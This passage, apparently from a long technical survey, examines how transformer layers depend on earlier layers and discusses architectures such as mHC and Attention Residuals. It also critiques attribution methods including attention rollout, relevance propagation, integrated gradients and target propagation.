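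Many of the 32 versions also come from runs that skip several neighbouring layers, which gives the last layer inputs it would not normally receive. It is safer to compare the same group size before and after training, as Kim and Lim recommend.

To test whether the connected component matters to the model, they subtracted it from the state just after the last layer of the group and let the remaining layers run. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length there. Removing the connected component raised perplexity more than the control in all 35 combinations of model and group size. In Pythia-6.9B, removing it for groups of three multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. The gap was much smaller for groups of six in the same model, where the factors were 1,253 and 898, and for groups of three in Amber-7B, where they were 1.8 and 1.05.

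For a pair of layers, this deletion has a simple meaning. It leaves

$$h + g_i(h) + g_j(h)$$

which is what the model would compute if the two layers ran side by side on the same input. In Pythia-6.9B, this multiplied perplexity by 6.6, against 3.0 for the random vector. The result seems to conflict with the finding of Lad and colleagues that swapping neighbours in the middle of a model does little harm.

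The conflict may arise because some parts of the network are more sensitive than others. Kim and Lim report one factor for each model and group size, so a few sensitive places could account for most of the damage. In another of their tests, removing layers 2 and 3 of Pythia-6.9B raised perplexity from 19.3 to 178.5, while removing layers 29 and 30 raised it only to 35.8.

Kim and Lim's results only partly match the division into halves that Csordás and colleagues found. In Pythia-410M, the connected components became concentrated in the early layers during training. But in five of the seven models, the adjacent pair of layers with the largest component is close to the output. In Amber-7B, the pair with the smallest component is layers 4 and 5, near the input. Weak dependence throughout the second half may therefore be a feature of Llama 3.1 70B and similar models, not of transformers in general.

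Kim and Lim also compared dependence with CKA, the similarity score that supporters of the near-chain view use. In all seven models, pairs of layers with more similar states tended to depend on each other less, with correlations ranging from −0.19 to −0.66. High similarity between neighbouring states is therefore a poor reason to expect strong dependence between neighbouring writes.

### Adjacent and distant dependence compared

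For two adjacent layers, Kim and Lim's measure and the removal test are the same, because layer $j$'s normal input is $h + g_i(h)$ and subtracting layer $i$'s write leaves $h$. The 0.54 figure therefore means that in Pythia-6.9B, removing the latest write typically changes the next layer's write by about half its length. Neighbouring layers depend on each other, and training strengthens the dependence.

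In a near-chain, older writes must also matter much less than the latest one. Kim and Lim's measurements of adjacent groups cannot establish this, because a layer that responds strongly to its neighbour may respond just as strongly to a layer far below it. The untrained model's value of 0.30 also shows that much of the response to a neighbour occurs without any learned connection.

According to the removal tests on Llama 3.1 70B, some layers also depend directly on much earlier ones, and the weights of GPT-2 small contain channels that could support this. This rules out the near-chain view as a general description of writes. But the map by Csordás and colleagues has few bright spots, which suggests that many of the dense graph's connections between distant layers have little effect on later tokens, at least on maths problems. The evidence so far fits a graph with many weak connections and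 fewer strong ones, some short and some long.

It is still unclear how dependence changes with distance on average. Both removal studies present their results as heat maps of maths problems, which don't give an average for each distance. A better test would use ordinary text, take one layer at a time, remove each earlier write from its input, and average the responses by distance, with random vectors of equal length for comparison.

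Even that test would miss some distant dependence. If layers 3 and 8 both write the same fact and one copy is enough for layer 30, removing either write alone changes little, but removing both changes a lot. Inclusion-exclusion would detect this if researchers applied it to distant layers, removing sets of writes from a single reader's input. The amount of computation doubles with each write added to the set, which is one reason Kim and Lim stopped at six layers.

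## Models whose layers can look up stored earlier outputs

In a standard transformer, layer 30 receives layer 3's output only as one term of a sum. Several newer designs, including some used in the largest open models of 2026, give later layers another way to read earlier outputs. A model's full state must contain everything from its run that a later layer can still read. In the standard design, the running sum at all token positions meets this requirement, so the residual Markov property holds. If later layers can also fetch a stored output, that output is part of the state too, and an experiment that replaces only the running sum leaves part of the original run in place.

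### Several streams in parallel

Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, replace the single residual stream with $n$ parallel ones, typically four. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, describe the design and a modified version from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Let $H^{(l)}$ hold the streams at one token position after $l$ layers, with one stream per row. Attention and the MLP count as separate layers here. The update is

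$$H^{(l)} = A_l H^{(l-1)} + b_l\, g_l\big(r_l H^{(l-1)}\big)$$

The row $r_l$ combines the $n$ streams into one input of ordinary width. The column $b_l$ distributes the layer's output over the streams, and the matrix $A_l$ mixes the streams. With one stream and all three set to 1, the update is ordinary residual addition.

The model computes $r_l$, $b_l$ and $A_l$ from learned constants and the current streams, so the next state depends on nothing else. All the streams at all positions therefore form a Markov chain together, with a state $n$ times the usual size at every depth. A single stream generally does not form a Markov chain on its own. If a researcher patches stream 1 after layer 11 but layer 12 reads almost entirely from stream 2, layer 12's output will barely change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that layer 12 makes little use of earlier layers' outputs.

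Working back through the update gives the number by which layer $i$'s output is multiplied in layer $l$'s input:

$$r_l\, A_{l-1} \cdots A_{i+1}\, b_i$$

In a standard transformer, this number is 1 for every pair of layers. Here, a layer can give one early output more weight than another, even if the two point in the same direction, as long as they are in different streams.

How long that separation lasts depends on the mixing. In a model with two streams, layer 3 might write only to stream 1 while a much later layer reads only stream 2. If each mixing step moves 10% of each stream into the other, then after twenty steps layer 3's output reaches the later layer multiplied by 0.49, close to the 0.5 that full averaging would give. If each step moves only 0.1%, the multiplier after twenty steps is 0.02.

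Trained models seem closer to the second case. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) finds that the mixing matrices stay near the identity, while reading and writing concentrate on some of the streams. Its ablations show that the model can't be reduced to two streams. Mixing appears to play a larger role in a preliminary test by Xie and colleagues, where learned mixing accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss from hyper-connections. But they enabled learned mixing before learned reading and writing, so the 0.022 includes any benefit that the three share.

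DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), only allows mixing matrices that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Products of such matrices have the same property, so amplification can't build up. In a 27-billion-parameter model without this restriction, repeated mixing could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times, and the loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps.

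The restriction also makes the total of the streams update like an ordinary residual stream. Because each column sums to 1, mixing redistributes values between streams without changing their total, and each layer then adds a multiple of its output. In practice, mixing preserves the total only approximately, because the procedure that enforces the column sums runs for a limited number of steps, as *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) explains. But the total is not a sufficient state. Streams holding 3 and 1 have the same total as streams holding 1 and 3, but a layer that reads only the first stream receives 3 in one case and 1 in the other.

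Picking one stream to represent the rest is no safer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) intervened on the streams of a running mHC model and found that some were redundant, some complementary and some unequal in importance. It warns that similar streams are not necessarily interchangeable.

### Attention over earlier layers

Attention Residuals dispense with the running sum. The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, introduced them in *Attention Residuals* (2026). The model stores every layer's output separately and builds each new input from the stored outputs. Write $w^{(0)}$ for the embedding and $w^{(i)}$ for the output of layer $i$, again counting attention and the MLP separately. The input to layer $l$ is

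$$x^{(l)} = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, w^{(i)}, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(w^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp\big(q_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(w^{(j)})\big)}$$

The vector $q_l$ is fixed after training, but the scores also depend on the stored outputs, so the weights vary with the text. Each token position looks up only its own earlier outputs.

Only layer $l$ uses the input $x^{(l)}$. The model stores only the layer's output, so the state is the list of all stored outputs at all positions, which grows with depth as in a DenseNet.

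Letting layers look up stored earlier outputs would change the result of the Canberra experiment by Qasim and colleagues. Suppose we replace the input to layer 20 with the donor's at every position. Layer 20 then produces the donor's output, but layer 21 mixes it with twenty stored vectors from the recipient's run (the embedding and the outputs of layers 1 to 19). To reproduce the donor's answer exactly, we would have to replace all twenty stored vectors.

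The data processing inequality still holds for the list, but only trivially, because the list always includes the embeddings and so contains all the information about the text at every depth. The individual inputs $x^{(l)}$ need not form a Markov chain, so information can disappear from one and return in a later one.

*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that keeping every output takes a lot of memory in a large model. Moonshot's block version therefore adds up the outputs within each block of consecutive layers. A layer can look up the embedding, the totals of finished blocks and the running total of its own block. In the team's 48-billion-parameter test model, 54 layers form nine blocks of six, so the state never exceeds ten vectors per token. Later layers still can't separate the outputs within one block's total.

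The Kimi Team argues that ordinary addition loses information irreversibly. Taken literally, this conflicts with a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that the state almost surely identifies the prompt. However, addition does stop later layers from reading overlapping writes separately.

### What the weights over depth show

The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ seem to show directly which earlier layers each layer uses. The Kimi Team plotted them, averaged over tokens, for a model with 16 attention layers and 16 MLPs. Layers generally gave the most weight to the output just before them, with some exceptions that reached much further back. The embedding kept a noticeable weight throughout, especially in the inputs to attention. MLPs relied more narrowly on recent outputs. The plots are heat maps, so they show a preference for nearby layers but not the average weight at each distance.

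This preference fits the near-chain view, but the weights don't measure how much a layer uses each output. RMSNorm removes differences in length from the scores, but the outputs that the weights multiply still differ in length. An output of length 10 with a weight of 0.2 contributes a vector of length 2, while an output of length 1 with a weight of 0.8 contributes a vector of length 0.8. The layer may also ignore much of what it receives. *Attention Residuals* reports that some layers' outputs receive a high weight whatever the input. So we still need to remove outputs and measure the response, recomputing the weights each time because each stored output helps determine its own weight.

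The Kimi Team also trained versions of this model that differed in what a layer could read:

| What each layer can read | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary running sum | 1.766 |
| Embedding and the last eight outputs | 1.764 |
| All earlier outputs, with fixed learned weights | 1.749 |
| Totals of blocks of four layers | 1.746 |
| All earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the text | 1.737 |

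They infer from the second row that selective access to distant layers matters more than access to many nearby ones, which is a reasonable inference for this design. But the model in that row also matched the ordinary transformer's loss, although none of its layers could directly read an output more than eight back, apart from the embedding. Its layers may have learned to relay older information, or choosing among recent outputs may have made up for losing the distant ones.

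The team also stresses that it is important for the weights to depend on the text, because DenseFormer, an earlier design with fixed weights, scored 1.767, no better than the ordinary model. But the team's own version with fixed weights achieved more than half of the full improvement. Much of the benefit therefore comes simply from weighting the layers differently.

### Reusing keys and values

Other designs keep the ordinary residual stream but let attention read keys or values from earlier layers. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Depths Attention*, let each head attend to two sets of entries at once. One is the usual set, from positions up to $p$ at the current layer. The other consists of keys and values that earlier layers stored at position $p$ itself:

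$$\mathrm{head}_p = \sum_{j \le p} \alpha_{pj}\, v_j^{(l)} + \sum_{i < l} \beta_{pi}\, v_p^{(i)}$$

The $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weights together sum to one. The state is now the residual stream plus all the stored keys and values. In the 700-million-parameter model, each stored key-value pair takes up 1,024 numbers per token, as many as the stream itself. Patching the stream after layer 20 changes the ordinary keys and values from layer 21 upwards, but the heads there can still look up everything the lower layers stored in the original run.

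Zhu and colleagues show attention heat maps for a few randomly chosen heads in four layers. In the middle and late layers, a substantial part of the attention goes to the stored entries. They don't break this down by layer distance, so we can't tell whether a head in layer 35 mostly looks up layer 34 or layer 3. They also say the function of these patterns remains unclear.

In their tests on small 48-layer models, adding the stored keys and values lowered the loss by 0.004 in models that normalise each block's input, and by 0.041 in models with post-norm. In its original form, post-norm normalises the running sum after every addition, which repeatedly shrinks what earlier layers wrote. If the post-norm models tested work this way, that would explain why they gain more from a separate store.

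In *Skip-Layer Attention*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried lookups a fixed number of layers back. In a 12-layer GPT-2 model, half the heads in a layer used their own queries with the keys and values from that earlier layer. These heads could look at all earlier positions as well as the current one.

| Layers back | Layers with such heads | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup | 0 | 3.383 |
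| 1 | 11 | 3.403 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.296 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.285 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.275 |
| 11 | 1 | 3.373 |

Looking nine layers back gave the best result, and looking one layer back made the model slightly worse. The table doesn't show whether the greater distance itself helped, because a longer distance also leaves fewer layers with anything to look up.

The baseline is also suspect, because the ordinary model's loss was 3.186 with texts of 4,096 tokens but 3.383 with texts of 16,384, the length used in the table. More context should not make prediction that much harder, so the ordinary model probably trained badly at the longer length, and the lookups may have helped mainly by making training easier. At 4,096 tokens, the best configuration Chen and colleagues found lowered the loss by only 0.01.

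In this design, the state can shrink again. With lookups nine layers back, layers 10, 11 and 12 read the keys and values of layers 1, 2 and 3. After layer 5, the state includes all three sets. After layer 10, it includes only those of layers 2 and 3, because no later layer reads layer 1's.

Value-residual designs reuse values alone, usually from the first layer. A simple version replaces each value vector with a mixture

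$$\tilde v_p^{(l)} = \lambda_l\, v_p^{(l)} + \mu_l\, v_p^{(1)}$$

where $\lambda_l$ and $\mu_l$ are learned numbers. The state is the stream plus the first layer's values at all positions. Layer 1 computes its values directly from the embeddings, so this extra part depends only on which token stands at each position (and on the position itself, in models that add it to the embedding). Patching the stream at layer 20 therefore leaves later heads with values from the recipient's own words. A large $\mu_l$ shows that a layer receives a lot of the first layer's values, but whether it uses them also depends on where its heads attend and what they write.

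Some models share keys and values between layers to save memory. According to Chen and colleagues, Brandon and colleagues proposed in 2024 that adjacent layers use the same ones. Suppose layers 11 and 12 are such a pair. Layer 12 computes its own queries but uses the keys and values that layer 11 computed from the state after layer 10. Between the two layers, the state must therefore include those keys and values, and patching only the residual stream leaves them unchanged. No layer after 12 uses them, so the residual stream is then a complete state again. A researcher can avoid the problem by patching only between sharing groups.

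### Released models

Sebastian Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, identifies several released models that use these designs. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights were released on 27 July 2026, uses Attention Residuals. DeepSeek V4 uses mHC, and GLM-5.3-Flash uses it with four streams. As recently as March, *Ablate and Rescue* noted that no trained mHC models were publicly available, so it released an mHC language model.

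According to Raschka's page *attention residuals*, the released checkpoint of the earlier Kimi Linear uses ordinary addition, and Moonshot tested Attention Residuals in a separate experiment. His K3 notes, however, describe Attention Residuals as already part of Kimi Linear. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Raschka's comparison of that model with K3 covers changes to the attention layers, so it doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro keeps Attention Residuals.

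*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses the block version. Each block covers four attention layers and four MoE layers (MLPs split into many parts, of which each token uses a few). Zhu and colleagues tested Mixture-of-Depths Attention on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and say that training at industrial scale needs further engineering.

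## Passing credit backwards one layer at a time

Many attribution methods start at a model's output and work back one layer at a time, using each layer's result to calculate the one below. This order is sound in principle, because each layer's full state in a standard transformer depends only on the full state of the layer below. But some methods pass back much less than the full state, often a single number per token. They also have to split credit between each block and the skip connection around it, and any error in that split recurs at every layer.

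### Attention rollout

Attention weights show how much each position draws on the others within one layer, but not how much the top layer draws on the original words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed to estimate this by multiplying the weights of all the layers together. Let $W_l$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, and let $V_l$ hold the vectors at all positions. Abnar and Zuidema write the layer as $V_{l+1} = V_l + W_l V_l$ and rescale so that each row of weights sums to one:

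$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection. The entry $R_{pj}$ is the credit that position $p$ in the top layer gives to input token $j$. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, the matrix product multiplies the weights along each route between two tokens and then adds the results for all the routes.

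This is itself a Markov chain, but over token positions. It can be pictured as a counter that starts at the last token in the top layer and moves down through the model. At each layer, the counter stays where it is with probability one half, and otherwise moves to a position drawn from the attention weights, which may be the same one. $R_{pj}$ is the probability that a counter starting at $p$ ends at token $j$. Each move depends only on the counter's current position, not on the vectors at that position.

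The omission matters because a head may read only part of a vector. Suppose in layer 1, token B attends entirely to token A and copies A's value into coordinate 1 of its own vector. Coordinate 2 still holds B's own value. In layer 2, token C attends to B through a head that reads only coordinate 1. Everything C gets from B therefore came from A, but rollout splits the credit for it equally between A and B.

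The original rollout formula would be exact, apart from the rescaling, if attention copied vectors unchanged and the model had no normalisation or MLPs. Real heads multiply each vector by value and output matrices, which can shrink it, rotate it or reverse its sign. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, also point out that rollout gives the same scores whichever output is being explained, and does not distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

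Rollout still improved on reading the attention weights of one layer. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer, without causal masking, to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They then replaced each input word with a placeholder and measured the effect on the answer. At the top layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. The advantage nearly disappeared on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model that they tested on sentiment classification. There, the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

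### How much credit the skip should get

The weight of 0.5 comes from adding two matrices and dividing by two, not from measuring a model. Its effect is easy to see with two tokens. Token A comes first and can attend only to itself, while token B attends half to A and half to itself in every layer. If the skip has weight $s$, the share of credit that stays with B at each layer is $s + (1-s)/2$, so after $L$ layers A receives

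$$1 - \left(\frac{1+s}{2}\right)^L$$

| Weight on the skip | Credit to A after 2 layers | Credit to A after 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 43.75% | 99.99% |
| 0.9 | 9.75% | 81% |

The attention weights are the same in every row. With two layers, the choice of skip weight alone changes the credit to A by a factor of almost eight.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the balance in BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in missing words and let each token attend in both directions. For a given run, they split the output of the attention block at each position exactly into one vector per input token. They then compared the length of the part that came from other tokens with the length of the part that came from the token itself. The first part's share of the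 two lengths is the mixing ratio:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and a skip weight of 0.5 | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Actual attention vectors, no skip | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Actual attention vectors and the skip | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, after normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout's fixed weight therefore overstates mixing between tokens by a factor of about 2.6 in BERT-base. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors that attention adds are much shorter than those carried by the skip connection. One reason is that heads often give large weights to tokens with short value vectors, so a large share of the attention weight adds little to the output.

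The other 81.2% includes both the skip connection's share and what a token draws from itself through attention. No single number can correctly replace 0.5. The ratio for individual tokens in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% and was higher in earlier layers. It averaged 37% in the smallest BERT model and 15% in BERT-large. The study did not cover MLPs or decoder-only models.

Even with a low ratio, the counter is likely to move at some point over many layers. If it leaves its position with probability 18.8% at each of BERT-base's twelve layers, it has only an 8% chance of never moving.

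Later methods replace the raw attention weights in the product with measured lengths. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) lists *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* and GlobEnc, both from 2022, among the methods that combine such lengths with rollout. Using lengths corrects the size of the skip but still leaves one number for each pair of tokens. In the example with tokens A, B and C, the two values in B's vector are equally long, so a length-based method would still divide the credit equally. Lengths also don't show whether two vectors point in opposite directions. If the context contributes a vector of length 1 that points against the token's own vector of length 3, the mixing ratio is 25%, although the context has only reduced the result.

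Some newer methods avoid the problem by carrying separate vectors for each source from layer to layer. DePass, a 2025 method that Jantsch and colleagues use as a baseline, passes these vectors forward through the model. In the example, it would keep A's value separate from B's inside B's vector, so the head that reads coordinate 1 would pick up only A's value.

### The predicted collapse onto the first token

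In the two-token example, A's share keeps growing with depth because causal masking lets the counter move to earlier positions but never to later ones. Once the counter reaches the first position, it can't leave. Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in a causal transformer with attention but no skips, all the credit ends up on the first token as depth increases. Real models don't behave this way, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem.

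Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the discrepancy to the missing skip connections. In their version, published in February, each layer has its own weight:

$$R_l = (1-\lambda_l)\,I + \lambda_l W_l, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{\lVert \text{attention write} \rVert}{\lVert \text{state} \rVert + \lVert \text{attention write} \rVert}$$

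They prove that the credit still collapses onto the first token if the sum of the $\lambda_l$ over infinitely many layers is infinite, and does not if the sum is finite. A constant skip weight, even 0.99, therefore only delays the collapse. Attention's share can also shrink steadily with depth and still produce a collapse, since shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum. Attention's share did fall with depth in most of the models that Herasimchyk and colleagues measured, but we can't tell from a finite number of layers whether the infinite sum would converge.

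For real models, the results at finite depth matter more. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured $\lambda_l$ in BLOOM, MPT and Falcon models with 30 to 70 layers, using 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens. With these values, the rollout from the final token gives early and late tokens more credit than those in the middle. They compared this distribution of credit with the average size of the gradient at each input position. For the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the rank correlation was −0.57 without skips and 0.91 with them. For MPT-7B, it rose from −0.43 to 0.88.

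This is good evidence that a rollout without skips gives the wrong profile of influence across positions. It does not show that the corrected version can identify the important words in a particular text, because both curves are averages over many texts and the calculation behind these correlations leaves out the words' content. The gradient is also another attribution method and does not measure the effect of removing a token. All the models tested use ALiBi, a position encoding that favours recent tokens, and the paper gives no equally precise finite-depth results for the rotary encodings that most current models use.

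Without a causal mask there is no first token to trap the counter, but rollout still loses detail with depth. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, a standard tool from the theory of Markov chains. If $r_i$ is the row of credits for position $i$, then

$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \lVert r_i - r_k \rVert_1$$

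where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values. A coefficient of 0 means that every position gives its credit to the same inputs in the same proportions. In the two-token, two-layer example it is 0.25 without a skip, 0.56 with a skip weight of 0.5 and 0.90 with a weight of 0.9.

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to predict people's age from metabolic measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient fell as depth increased, so the rollout's rankings of the inputs became more alike across positions. They stress that this pattern alone is not evidence of learning, because multiplying such matrices tends to produce it anyway. The rankings agreed only weakly with those from a method based on gradients of the prediction.

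### Splitting relevance at an addition

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps a score for every coordinate of every vector instead of one score per token. It starts with the score of the output being explained and divides it among the inputs to the last layer, then divides those scores among the inputs to the layer below. The conservation condition requires the total to stay the same throughout. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) points out that the original rule covers only consecutive layers, so it does not specify what to do where a skip connection rejoins a block.

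A natural rule is to divide each coordinate's relevance in proportion to the two numbers that the model added. If $h_i$ came along the skip, $w_i$ came from the block and their sum has relevance $R_i$, then

$$R^{\text{skip}}_i = \frac{h_i}{h_i + w_i}\,R_i, \qquad R^{\text{block}}_i = \frac{w_i}{h_i + w_i}\,R_i$$

The two shares add up to $R_i$, so the rule satisfies the conservation condition. If the state holds 3 and the block adds 1, three quarters of the relevance goes to the skip connection.

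Problems arise when the two numbers nearly cancel. Suppose the state holds 100, the block adds −99, and the sum has relevance 1. The skip then receives a relevance of 100 and the block −99. Chefer and colleagues use a similar example to show that scores can explode while their total stays constant. In a linear model these large scores would be correct, because the state pushes the result up by 100 and the block pushes it down by 99. But in a real network the rules for the layers below are approximate, and a 1% error in a score of 100 is as large as all the relevance being explained. This cancellation could be common in transformers, since some heads and MLP neurons seem to remove what earlier layers added.

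Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two branches. If the total relevance is $R$ and the unscaled branch totals are $S_h$ and $S_w$, the new totals are

$$\frac{|S_h|}{|S_h| + |S_w|}\,R \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|S_w|}{|S_h| + |S_w|}\,R$$

This keeps the scores small, but it discards the sign of each branch's total. In the example, the skip gets 0.503 and the block gets 0.497, so a block that removed 99% of the signal receives nearly half the credit for what remains. Chefer and colleagues then combine the relevance of each attention weight with its gradient, keep only the positive values, average over heads, add the identity for the skip, and multiply the resulting matrices across layers. Their method therefore also reduces each layer to a single number for each pair of tokens.

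Work on image networks offers other ways to divide the relevance. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* describes splitting it between the two branches either equally or according to the ratio of their outputs. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) normalises the two branches before adding them, because differences in their scale otherwise cause artefacts. The equal split conserves the total relevance perfectly but can still assign it to the wrong places, the same fault as rollout's 0.5. In a 32-layer transformer, which has 64 additions, the path that bypasses every block would receive $2^{-64}$ of the relevance even if the blocks had added almost nothing.

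Normalisation creates another difficulty. A common way to score inputs is to multiply each one by the slope of the output with respect to it. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that when these scores pass back through layer normalisation, their total shrinks by the factor

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about 0.001% of the total survives. The reason is that making the whole input slightly longer leaves the normalised output almost unchanged. In models that normalise only the copy entering each block, the scores passing back through the block then sum to almost nothing, while those on the skip are unaffected. Freezing the size by which the model divides avoids this loss.

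AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) adds rules for attention's softmax and matrix products. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) object in *LIG* that such methods need new rules whenever the model's operations change.

### Integrated gradients within a layer

Suzuki and colleagues use integrated gradients instead. This method moves the input in a straight line from a chosen baseline $x(0)$ to its real value $x$ and adds up the slopes along the way:

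$$\mathrm{IG}_d = \big(x_d - x_d(0)\big) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x(a))}{\partial x_d}\, da$$

The contributions sum to $f(x) - f(x(0))$, so a form of conservation holds without a special rule for each operation. A layer's output is a vector, so Suzuki and colleagues define $f$ as the distance between the current output and the baseline output.

Layer-wise Integrated Gradients stays within one layer. It calculates how much each input token contributes to each attention head and how much each head contributes to the layer's output, then multiplies these contributions and sums over the heads. The result is compared with integrated gradients for the whole layer at once. If the two agree, dividing the layer into steps has lost little.

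In BERT-base, over 1,700 sentences, how closely the two sets of contributions agreed depended on the baseline for the whole-layer calculation. The average distance between them was at best 0.214 when the baseline for every token was the vector of the token whose output was being explained, and at best 0.769 when the baseline was zero. For comparison, two sets that each give all the credit to a different token are 1.41 apart.

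The treatment of the skip probably explains much of this difference. In the step from the heads to the layer's output, Suzuki and colleagues hold the skip's input fixed, so the heads receive all the credit. When the baseline for every token is the explained token's own vector, the skip's input also stays fixed in the whole-layer calculation, so neither calculation gives the skip credit. With a baseline of zero, the skip's input changes in the whole-layer calculation, and only that calculation gives the skip credit. When Suzuki and colleagues added an estimate of the token's own contribution to the whole-layer result, the best distance was again large, at 0.784. They warn against comparing distances across baselines, because the baseline also changes the scale. This explanation therefore needs a direct test that gives the skip its own branch.

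### Sending a target backwards

Jantsch and colleagues avoid dividing credit at additions. They start with the row of the unembedding matrix for the token they want to explain. The dot product of this vector with any write is the write's direct effect on the token's score, if the final normalisation is frozen. They then carry the vector, which they call the target, backwards through the layers:

$$t^{(l)} = t^{(l+1)} + B_{l+1}\,t^{(l+1)}$$

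The first term comes from the skip connection, which passes the target back unchanged. $B_{l+1}$ carries the target back through a linear approximation of layer $l+1$. The score of layer $l$'s write is $w^{(l)} \cdot t^{(l)}$.

In the earlier linear example, the input was 1, layer 1 wrote 0.5 times its input, and layer 2 wrote 0.4 times its input. The target is 1 at the output and $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$ below layer 2. Layer 1's write of 0.5 therefore scores $0.5 \times 1.4 = 0.7$, which matches the total effect found by removing layer 1.

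When the terms of a sum nearly cancel, the method no longer has to divide by a small number. Both terms receive the same target $t$, so their scores, $h \cdot t$ and $w \cdot t$, always add up to $(h + w) \cdot t$. A state of 100 and a write of −99 still get large scores of opposite sign, but these are their actual contributions to the sum.

The approximation is made inside the blocks. Many current MLPs multiply two numbers computed from the same input, and either could be given full credit for the product, so Jantsch and colleagues give each half. They make similar choices for queries, keys and values, though the best balance depended on the task. Giving 50% to 70% of the credit to the content being moved helped with ranking input tokens, but about 20% worked better for ranking heads and neurons.

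They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by removing the highest-ranked tokens, and separately by keeping only those tokens. With a good ranking, removing the tokens makes the correct answer much less likely, and keeping only them preserves it. The total score is the difference between the two results.

| Method | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
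| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Attention weights averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Rollout did worse than a random ranking on factual statements. This may be partly because it favours early tokens in decoder models unless users correct for the mask, as Abnar and Zuidema had warned. On reading comprehension, averaging the attention weights did almost as well as the new method, so tracking content was not essential there. Tracking content made the greatest difference on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

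Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores for all 1,024 attention heads with the effects of patching each head, on 200 sentences in which the model has to name an indirect object. The correlation was 0.80, and both methods ranked 14 of the same heads in their top 20. This comparison is better evidence than the removal tests, because those replace tokens with zero vectors that the model never saw in training.

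However, the scores do not add up to the output. On factual statements, the average gap between their sum and the target's score was 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for multiplying each input by its gradient. Jantsch and colleagues attribute the gap to their treatment of softmax, which they chose for stability. They estimate that it loses about 2.3% per layer, which over 32 layers accounts for roughly the whole gap. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking components than for measuring what percentage of an answer each one supplied.

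### When working back by layer is valid

A backward pass can go through the model one layer at a time if it keeps a vector for every position and treats the skip connection as a separate branch. These two conditions are enough because a write can affect the output only through the full state. The skip connection's weight is then exactly 1, as in the model, so it needs no estimating. LRP keeps a score for every coordinate, so it can also meet both conditions if it does not divide relevance equally at additions or discard signs.

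Rollout does not meet these conditions, even with an accurate skip weight, because a token's share of the credit does not determine what the next layer reads from its vector. Rollout can describe how attention spreads influence over positions on average, as in the work of Herasimchyk and colleagues, but it is a poor guide to why a model gave a particular answer.

A valid backward pass still describes the run that actually took place. Jantsch and colleagues note that their backward pass ignores interactions between components, so it may fail when two heads matter only in combination. In models whose layers can look up stored outputs, the pass also needs a separate branch for each stored output that a layer reads.

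## Giving each layer its share of the output

Rollout, relevance propagation and similar methods trace credit for the output back to the input tokens. Other methods give each layer a single number, its share of the final output. The residual stream makes this split easy because the final state is a sum with one term per layer. But removing a layer with a large share may barely change the output, and a layer with no share may be essential.

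### Scores that add up

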